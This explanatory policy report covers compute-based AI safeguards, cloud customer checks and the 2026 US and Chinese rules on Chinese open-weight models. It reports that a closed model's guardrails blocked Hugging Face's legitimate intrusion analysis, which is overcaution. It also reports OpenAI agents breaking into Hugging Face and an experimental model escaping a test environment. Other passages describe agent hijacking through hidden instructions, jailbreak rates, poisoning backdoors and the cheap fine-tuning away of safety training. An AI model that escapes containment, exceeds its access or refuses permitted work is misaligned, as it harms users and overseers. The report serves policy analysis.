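# AI safeguards in chips, clouds and data centres that apply whatever country a model comes from

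## Why safeguards might be placed in infrastructure instead of in models

An infrastructure-level safeguard is a check or limit on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) that sits in a chip, cloud service, hosting service or data centre rather than in the AI model itself. Examples include a requirement that cloud companies identify who is renting their chips, and chip firmware that reports the chip's location. Every model needs processing power, or compute, to be trained and to run, so a rule attached to compute can therefore cover models from any country. Researchers had worked on such rules for some years before July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that came close to the best American ones and then published it for anyone to download.

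### Weights, training and inference

Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers a network multiplies by are its weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines as the fundamental numerical parameters behind a model's behaviour. Moonshot's model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. They are stored on disk as a long list of numbers, which costs almost nothing to copy.

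Training sets a model's weights. A program feeds the network large amounts of data, repeatedly measuring how far its outputs are from the wanted ones and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers divide training into pretraining, which builds a model's basic abilities and takes a great deal of compute, and post-training, which refines how the model performs specific tasks. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on much less data, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. Inference is the use of the finished model to calculate outputs from inputs, with the weights fixed.

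*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. Inference for all of a model's users together generally takes many times the compute used to train it, but a single user can do a lot with a small share of that. So a regulator would look for a few enormous jobs to find the training of a frontier model, but would have to pick out small jobs from a mass of harmless ones to find harmful use.

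### What a developer can control after release

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers send it prompts over the internet. Because every request passes through its systems, the developer can filter prompts and answers, look for suspicious patterns across accounts, close an account, or take the model out of service.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). In June the US government had effectively forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). A government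 can force a model off the market only if someone can switch it off.

The filters also block legitimate work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a central repository of open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion data with a closed American model, but its guardrails classed the request as hacking and blocked it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts how Hugging Face then analysed the data on its own machines with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

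Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. (Such a model need not be fully open source, since publishers often withhold the training data and code.) Once someone has downloaded the parameters, the publisher cannot see the prompts given to that copy, block the user by closing an account or recall the file. Fine-tuning can cheaply remove the refusals that a developer trained into the model, and sometimes removes them by accident. A licence may forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that publishers can enforce such terms, and cite the Chinese military's alleged use of models from the American company Meta in breach of their licence.

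A closed model can also leave its developer's control. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or insiders could steal unpublished weights and run them, and the thieves might be criminal groups or hostile states, on which legal penalties have little effect. The case for infrastructure-level safeguards starts from the fact that anyone who has the weights, whether published or stolen, still needs chips to run them.

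### The layers between a chip and a user

Several companies usually stand between the maker of a chip and the person who types a prompt. Each controls something different and can see different activity.

| Layer | Who controls it | What that party can see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The designer sets its functions and firmware; the owner operates it | The designer sees little after the sale; the owner can read counters of operations, memory traffic and power |
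| Server | The owner controls the machine; a tenant may control the software on it | How hard each chip is working |
| Data centre | The operator of the building and its networks | Total power use, data traffic in and out, who enters |
| Cloud provider | The company that rents out the chips | Customer and payment details, hardware rented, hours used; not normally the customer's code or data |
| Hosting service | The company that distributes model files or runs models for others | Which files an account downloads or, if it runs the model, which model answers and what customers send it |
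| User | The person or firm with a task to do | Its own prompts and answers; everything, if it runs the model on its own machines |

The chips in this report are AI accelerators, processors built for the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks. A server, or node, is a single computer that may hold several accelerators, and a cluster is a group of linked servers that work on one job. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "compute provider" for a company that makes this hardware available, even if only to itself, so the term also covers a developer that runs its own data centres and has no outside customers. One company can have several roles. Google, for example, designs accelerators, runs data centres, rents them out and develops models.

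Cloud providers already collect names, addresses and payment details, though Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake much of this. Records of which hardware a customer rented, and for how many hours, are far harder to falsify, because the provider generates them itself for billing. By combining these with power and network records, a provider can probably tell whether a very large job is training or inference and estimate how much compute it took. It cannot ordinarily tell which model a customer is running, or on what data, unless it inspects the customer's code. Providers can therefore cut off an account easily, and routinely do, but Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could not yet cut off a particular model without that inspection.

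A hosting service that runs models for its customers has the missing information, because it chooses the model and processes the prompts. Hosting also shows most clearly that a model can run outside its country of origin. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. It told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. American companies handle those prompts under American law, although the weights came from China.

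Heim and colleagues propose a role for compute providers like that of banks, which must identify customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines, which check passengers and can refuse to board them. Providers would secure models against theft, keep records, verify what customers say about their work, and enforce rules by withdrawing access. This would not cover a firm that runs downloaded weights on its own chips, because it uses neither a cloud provider nor a hosting service. For such a firm, safeguards could be placed only in the building or the chip.

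### Three properties of compute

The standard argument for regulating AI through compute, rather than through data, algorithms or the models themselves, is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Sastry and colleagues set out this argument in 2024, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) builds on the same three properties.

Compute is detectable because frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, usually close together, that need a lot of power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, and facilities of that size are hard to hide.

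Computing power is excludable because a chip is a physical object. Whoever possesses the chip decides who may use it and can cut off access by unplugging it. A chip's capacity is also finite, so processing power that one party is using is unavailable to others. Weights and algorithms have neither property once someone publishes them, since any number of people can hold copies at once. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm, which, like a set of weights, was only information.

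It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one addition or multiplication of the kind a neural network consists of. A rough total for a training run is

number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time.

If 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second ran at 40% of that rate for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That would exceed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer.

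Sastry and colleagues add the concentration of the supply chain as a fourth property. According to the figures they had in 2024, Nvidia held more than 90% of the market for the design of data-centre graphics processors, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A rule that binds these few companies would therefore cover most of the world's AI chips. But this depends on the current market, and Ansari argues that the time during which it will hold is shrinking.

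This case has two weaknesses. The first is that although compute can be measured, Ansari points out that regulators in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. The second is that only large installations are detectable, which is the more serious problem for models whose weights are already public. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a single copy of a model can run on relatively little compute, that finding all such copies is extremely difficult, and that compute governance will do less about small deployments when weights are easy to get. They also recommend leaving small-scale compute out of regulation to protect privacy. Their argument is strongest for training new frontier models. For inference, it holds to the extent that the user wants to run many copies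 or the model is large. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is too large for an ordinary laptop.

### The dispute of July 2026 and what followed

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and was much cheaper than comparable American models. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company denied. Just Security calls the accusation technically weak and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the timing made any influence from Fable 5 unlikely.

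On 20 July the news site Axios reported that the Trump administration was weighing ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. The options included procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which relays the report. The year before, the Commerce Department had also examined whether to add several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations with which American firms need a licence to do certain business.

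The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others urged Washington to preserve access to downloadable models. Nearly 200 startups also objected to broad restrictions, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that OpenAI and Google signed the letter after first holding back. The signatories had their own interests in the matter, and Forlini notes that Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models.

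Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on its website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He conceded that such models may carry more risk than closed ones, wherever they come from, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and a release cannot be undone. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He instead asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

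No general ban followed. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. In November Reuters reported that officials had still "stopped short" of restricting Chinese AI companies and were discussing a milder step, requiring American firms to disclose publicly which Chinese models they use. Hindustan Times, which carried the report, added that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

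The firmer measures have applied to compute. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole in its chip restrictions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, though they could not import them. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule took effect immediately and requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November, and reports that some operators already providing such services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

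Moonshot is particularly exposed to the rule because it trains its models largely on rented overseas chips. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between major releases could become twelve or more if it lost that access entirely, and that Kimi K4 might slip to the middle of 2027, as The Business Times reported. The rule can delay K4, but it has no effect on copies of K3 that people have already downloaded and run on their own machines.

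Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the leaders of both chambers and the relevant committees agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The defence bill had not yet passed.

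## What it means for a safeguard to ignore where a model was made

A rule about AI is origin-neutral if it applies in the same way whatever country a model comes from. If a Chinese and an American laboratory produced identical weights, and the same customer ran both on the same chips for the same task, an origin-neutral rule would give the same result for both. Such a rule may still treat customers differently by nationality, or apply only to chips in certain countries, as several of the rules that governments adopted or considered in 2026 do.

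### Five things a rule can depend on

Some rules depend on the model's origin. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests that the US Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models, under powers it already has over foreign information technology. The department used those powers in June 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. It reasoned that Russian law compelled Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services, which made its software an unacceptable risk however well it worked. If the department banned Moonshot's models on the same grounds, Moonshot could not get the ban lifted by improving them.

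Other rules depend on the customer's nationality. VOA reports that the American rule of November 2026 on remote access to compute applies to customers headquartered in China and certain other countries, whatever model they are working on. It would cover a Chinese company that rented enough advanced chips overseas to fine-tune an American model, but not an American company running Kimi K3 on the same chips. Governments can apply the same criterion to American models, as in the June order on Anthropic's Fable 5. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, describes that order as a ban on access by allies, which the administration later reversed.

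The location of the chip a model runs on is separate from where the model was made. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) proposes barring federal contractors and others who handle sensitive government information from using models that process data on servers located in, or accessible to, countries that the United States has designated as adversaries. This rule would allow DeepSeek's weights on a closed server in Virginia but not an American model on a server in Shanghai.

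A rule can also depend on a model's measured capability, meaning what it can do in tests or, failing that, a rough proxy such as training compute. Safety tests count too, since they measure how readily a model does harmful things when asked. Fedasiuk proposes requiring every model distributed through American cloud providers to reach minimum scores on standard safety tests, including one for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. He expects this to exclude many Chinese models. The rule would still be neutral, because it would also exclude any American model that failed, and a Chinese developer could get its model admitted by making it safer.

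The fifth possibility is how someone uses a model. The Atlantic Council, in an article against banning Chinese models, recommends that regulators and prosecutors focus on "conduct, not code", for example by enforcing existing rules against credential fraud and trade-secret theft. A law against phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords) applies whichever model wrote the messages.

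A safeguard can also depend on how a developer distributes a model, which is independent of these five factors. CEPA reports that the administration's voluntary framework, under which laboratories give the authorities access to frontier models 30 days before release, applies only to closed models.

### China's proposed controls on its own models

China has also proposed a rule that depends on origin, but it covers exports, whereas American proposals to restrict Chinese models cover imports. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The central test is whether a restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it, according to the Commerce Ministry's answers to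 questions in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). An American laboratory with an identical model would have no duties under the rule.

A model's origin is only the first condition for needing a licence. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the core technology of a large model, including its weights, would need one if the model also met any one of three conditions: 10^26 FLOP of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. On current estimates, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 FLOP, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten condition is the vaguest, because a model could qualify by overall performance, the number of requests it receives or some other measure, and the draft doesn't name a body to do the ranking.

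The draft's prohibitions also depend on training data and use. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists among the proposed prohibitions large models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services, high-performance agents for defence and other highly sensitive systems, and certain tools that generate malicious code.

*技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an article by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that a restricted model could be treated differently depending on how it went abroad. Foreign customers could keep using the model without an export licence through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API, the channel through which one program sends requests to another). Installing the weights on a customer's servers abroad would require a licence. A developer that ran the weights in its own overseas cloud, or published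 them for anyone to download, would receive the licence more or less automatically on filing. The rule would not apply to weights that are already public, including existing copies of K3.

The automatic licences limit how much the controls could prevent misuse. The ministry's spokesperson warns in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that non-state actors might acquire technologies such as automated malicious-code generation. The draft would prohibit exports of the most dangerous tools of that kind, but once a developer publishes a general-purpose model under an automatic licence, anyone can download it, including criminal groups. ChinaTalk considers the controls on frontier models to be mainly about protecting intellectual property.

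So far the announcement has led to registrations but no final rule. Since 16 October exporters have had to register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance, including transfers already under way. Within about a week, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax confirmed its registration covered some recent and forthcoming models. The public consultation closed on 15 November. On 20 November Akin described the scope of the controls as unsettled, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still treats them as a proposal.

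The table compares the draft with the American rules and proposals above.

| Rule or proposal | Model's origin | Customer's nationality | Chip's location | Measured capability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a Chinese developer's models, on the Kaspersky precedent | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | No | Yes | Yes, overseas data centres | No | No |
| Fedasiuk's server rule | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, work with sensitive government information |
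| Fedasiuk's minimum safety scores | No | No | American cloud providers only | Yes | No |
| China's Announcement 48 (draft) | Yes | Mostly no | In part | Yes | In part |

In its answers, the Commerce Ministry says the controls target no particular country, but it also promises easier treatment for some technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. That promise is the reason for the label "Mostly no".

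### Two hard cases

The Atlantic Council asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to one that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative later hosted in Europe. Suppose a start-up in San Francisco takes the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, fine-tunes them for legal work and sells access from servers in Ireland. To apply an origin rule, a regulator must decide which country this model comes from. If it counts as Chinese however much others alter it, the rule could cover what Fedasiuk estimates are thousands of derivative models, made by developers with no connection to China's security services. If fine-tuning makes it American, anyone can escape the rule with a little extra training. A legislature could specify how much alteration changes a model's origin, but regulators would then rely largely on developers' own accounts of what they had changed.

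The other criteria give clearer answers. The cloud provider's customer is an American company, which knows who its own customers are. The chips are in Ireland. Testers can measure the model's capability, but they would have to test the fine-tuned version, not only the original. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of both an open model, Llama 2, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. As few as ten training examples were enough, and the process cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. European guidelines place a developer's duties on someone who modifies a model only if the modification is significant, and Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes far too little compute to count.

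A model's origin can still matter through its licence. Just Security notes that K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over 12 months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. If the start-up had built on K3 and grown to that size, it might have a contract with Moonshot whose terms its customers had never seen.

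In the second case, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the attacking agents were OpenAI's and the model that helped with the investigation was Chinese. A ban on Chinese models would not have stopped the attack, and it would have deprived Hugging Face of that help. Rules on the customer's nationality would not have separated attacker from defender either, since both companies are American. The two differed in what they used the models for, which the closed model's guardrails had misclassified. Asking OpenAI what it wanted its compute for would not have helped. According to the preliminary accounts that the Atlantic Council relies on, an experimental model escaped from a test environment, so a truthful answer would have been something like "safety testing".

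### The argument for neutral safeguards

The argument for basing safeguards on infrastructure, and leaving origin out of them, has four premises:

1. A model's country of origin is a poor predictor of how dangerous it is.
2. Dangerous use needs a substantial amount of compute.
3. That compute is concentrated, and within reach of law.
4. The companies that run the infrastructure can tell dangerous use from ordinary use.

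The first premise is a reason to drop origin as a criterion. The other three are reasons to think that safeguards in infrastructure can catch misuse without it, and they could be false even if the first is true. Wherever a dangerous model comes from, a rule for data centres will not catch its misuse if the model runs on one desktop computer, or if a cloud company cannot distinguish an attack from a software test.

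### How well origin predicts danger

The best-known evidence that a model's origin does matter comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluators ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of using the company's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so filters on that service did not affect the results.

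Part of the evaluation tested whether agents could be hijacked. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. NIST defines hijacking as hiding malicious instructions in material the agent will read, such as a website or an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the American frontier models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, and R1-0528 answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

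These are large gaps, and later tests had similar results. Just Security counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and describes the models' safeguards as consistently weak. According to CEPA, the UK's AI Security Institute also found the cybersecurity safeguards on Chinese open models easy to bypass. But the harm a model can do depends on its ability as well as on what it refuses. In NIST's evaluation, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. An attacker in 2025 who chose a DeepSeek model because it refused less would therefore have had a less capable model.

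It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from nationality. NIST tested models from only one Chinese developer, and TechRepublic cautions that the results apply to the versions tested, not to every Chinese or open-weight model. All three DeepSeek models were open-weight, while gpt-oss was the only open-weight American model, and the headline averages combine several American models. The choice of models was also political, though that does not make the measurements wrong. A presidential plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". Testing at the UK institute has been lopsided in the other direction, since Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive its own assessment there.

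The jailbreak figures matter most for misuse by people who will not go to much trouble. A determined attacker could fine-tune an American open-weight model and soon have one that answers nearly everything too. Hijacking is different because its victims are ordinary users who want the model's defences to work, so a model's built-in resistance matters a great deal to them.

NIST measured the behaviour of particular models, and a rule can depend on that behaviour directly. Just Security favours restrictions on Chinese models, but it starts by proposing standards that any model would have to meet, "American or foreign". The standards would cover jailbreaks, agent hijacking and backdoors, and Just Security expects that no Chinese model would currently come close to meeting them. Just Security would also test models for ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. A standard that names an adversary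 is no longer neutral, even though NIST did find that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

Chinese intelligence law is a better reason to care about origin, but the risk it creates comes from where the servers are and who operates them. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese companies to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, which is a direct concern for services that run in China. Fedasiuk writes that one request to the API of DeepSeek's V3 model can carry up to 100,000 words, which may include a company's code and earlier conversations, and the Chinese authorities could demand this data. Just Security accepts that no data flows to China when a firm runs the same weights entirely on American hardware.

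The remaining risk is a possible backdoor, a hidden behaviour in the weights that a particular input triggers. Research by Anthropic and the UK institute, which Fedasiuk cites, found that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data could create one in a model with 13 billion parameters. Because a model with a backdoor can pass the usual safety tests, testing cannot fully replace knowing who made the model and who could pressure them. Neither Fedasiuk nor Just Security cites a case of a Chinese laboratory planting a backdoor. The closest finding, by the security company CrowdStrike, is that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt touched on subjects the Party considers sensitive. This is a real defect, but the finding does not show that anyone intended it.

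Other events in 2026, by contrast, involved American models. A closed American model caused the Hugging Face break-in. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that in April Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The government issued its order on Fable 5 two months later. These few cases do not show that American models are more dangerous than Chinese ones. American developers also publish far more about their tests than Chinese developers do, according to Just Security, so outsiders would probably hear of more American problems even if the risks were equal. Fedasiuk reports that Google has found malware that queries Qwen models, which are Chinese, for new code during an intrusion.

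The premise therefore holds better for some dangers than for others. In 2025 a model's origin predicted fairly well how easily someone could get past its refusals, though a direct test predicted this better. Origin predicted poorly which models could do the most damage. A government choosing software for a defence ministry should still consider origin, because it is evidence about the risk of espionage through hidden backdoors, which tests are poor at detecting.

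### Where the compute is, and whose law reaches it

Gomes cites two studies of where AI computing is concentrated. Pilz and colleagues (2025), at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's clusters of graphics processors (GPUs, the most common AI accelerators) and China about 15%, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) counted public cloud regions, the locations where cloud companies offer their services. They found them in 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. China and the United States together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52.

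Compute looks far more concentrated in the first set of figures than in the second, because the second counts regions and so gives a small site the same weight as an enormous one. Total performance is the better measure for training frontier models. Someone who only wants to run a downloaded model could rent GPUs in any of the 30 countries.

Although this compute is concentrated, it falls under more than one country's laws. The United States and China can each regulate clusters within their own borders, but neither can send inspectors into the other's data centres. A safeguard that covered nearly all large clusters would need both governments to take part. The United States extends its reach by attaching conditions to the chips it exports, as in the remote-access rule of November.

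Moonshot's reaction to that rule is an early test of how far this reach extends. The company has stepped up its efforts to rent compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, according to sources cited in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. One of them said that the capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall. For now, the law constrains Moonshot because the company has few other sources of compute. That may change, because developers including DeepSeek and Zhipu, the maker of GLM 5.2, have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for determining whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

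Neither set of figures includes personal computers. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions of open models on consumer hardware, without a cloud company. Gomes also cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. As an ability gets cheaper, it can spread from large clusters, which governments can find, to machines they cannot. The premise is therefore well supported for frontier training, but much less so for the use of smaller models.

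### Whether restriction pushes users out of sight

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models could backfire by moving activity that could have been audited to places with little oversight. If a government restricts access without offering a supervised alternative, he expects some users to turn to unapproved tools, rely more on foreign clouds, or move to providers outside Western regulation. He thinks monitored clouds with subsidised access would keep more users under oversight, although people who want to avoid it would still leave. He would prefer to let weights circulate widely and build checks into the hardware that runs them.

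Some of Gomes's evidence is direct, but it concerns other kinds of restriction. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. This shows that export controls on chips lead to smuggling. Gomes also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is good evidence that people ignore workplace bans, but an employee who secretly uses a public chatbot escapes only the employer's supervision. The company that runs the chatbot can still see the prompts.

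The growth of Hugging Face to more than two million public models and the spread of tools for running them at home show that users have alternatives. Both happened while open weights were freely available, so restriction cannot have caused them. None of this evidence comes from a country where users left after open-weight models were restricted, and Gomes infers the comparison between policies from related cases. The inference is plausible, and he states it cautiously, conceding that access limits can reduce real risks in some contexts.

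The same reasoning applies to safeguards in infrastructure. Gomes warns that too many demands on governed hardware would push users towards ungoverned alternatives, and Moonshot's search for chips in Europe and China is a more direct example of this than the cases he cites. An origin-neutral rule removes one motive for leaving, because a law firm or start-up that wants a cheap Chinese model is allowed to run it on a supervised cloud. People who want to do what the safeguard is meant to catch would still have a reason to leave.

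## Identifying the customers who rent computing power

Customer identification, often called "know your customer" or KYC, requires a compute provider to find out who is renting its chips, who owns that customer and what the customer plans to use the chips for. The American rule of November 2026 in effect requires such checks at data centres abroad. It restricts companies from particular countries based on this information, but governments could also use the information in other ways.

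### The provider as an intermediary

Heim and colleagues propose that regulators go through compute providers, rather than question every AI company, to find out whether anyone is training a very powerful model. Each provider usually serves several AI companies, so the regulator has fewer firms to deal with, and the provider can pick out the few customers whose usage is large enough to matter. Heim and colleagues also consider control through providers more precise than export controls on chips, because a provider can start, limit or end a customer's access at any time, whereas a manufacturer decides only once whether to sell a chip.

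Under this scheme, the provider keeps records of customers and their usage, but often shows them to the government only when the law already requires it, for example under a warrant or after a breach of sanctions. Regulators might require a report on a very large training run even without any suspicion. The records would also help investigators after an incident, because they link the computing used to a real person or company.

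A developer that runs its own data centres would have the same duties, though it would be checking itself. The proposal also deliberately leaves out most of the market. Heim and colleagues are concerned with companies running workloads that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and they do not want to burden individuals and small firms, so a criminal who rents eight chips for a weekend would go unnoticed.

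### How a scheme works, step by step

A full customer-identification scheme would have seven steps:

1. **Identity.** The customer gives its legal name, registration, address and payment details. The provider checks them against company registers and sanctions lists.
2. **Beneficial owner.** The provider traces the chain of ownership to the people or parent company that ultimately control the customer.
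3. **Stated purpose.** The customer says what it wants the chips for, such as training a language model or forecasting the weather.
4. **Running total.** The provider adds up the chip-hours that the customer uses across all its accounts. One chip working for one hour is one chip-hour.
5. **Alert.** The provider's system flags the account when the total passes a threshold, or when the usage no longer fits the stated purpose.
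6. **Report.** The provider examines the alert and, if the law requires it, sends the details to a regulator.
7. **Refusal.** The provider declines the customer, limits its access or closes the account.

Chip-hours convert easily into FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million chip-hours. A customer that rented 1,000 such chips for 90 days would use 2.16 million chip-hours, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That would not trigger an alert if the threshold were 10^26 FLOP.

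The first three steps rely on what the customer says, and only the fourth uses the provider's own billing records. The provider also learns less than it might expect from an honest answer to the third question, because "running a chatbot" describes both a help desk and a tool for fraud. None of the seven steps requires the provider to ask which country a model came from, so a government could make such a scheme apply regardless of origin.

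### Executive Order 14110 and the Remote Access Security Act

The United States came close to having a scheme of this kind. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, as Heim and colleagues summarise it, directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. These rules would have covered only foreign customers, wherever the model came from. Heim and colleagues wanted to add domestic customers whose usage reached frontier levels, since an American company can also train a dangerous model.

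The department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A few days earlier, the outgoing administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also controlled the export of some model weights. The new administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law from the shipment of chips to their use over a network. The bill had not become law by mid-November, according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and it is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach to the defence bill.

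In January 2026, US export rules began to require customer checks in one narrow case. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, set conditions for selling certain chips to China. One condition is that the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

By then renting computing power had become a common way round the export controls. Since October 2023 American rules had barred the export of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it was unclear whether they covered chips that stayed in a country such as Malaysia while a Chinese company used them over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips.

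Newspapers have reported several cases of Chinese companies using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, was using Blackwell chips in Japan through Datasection, a local data-centre company.

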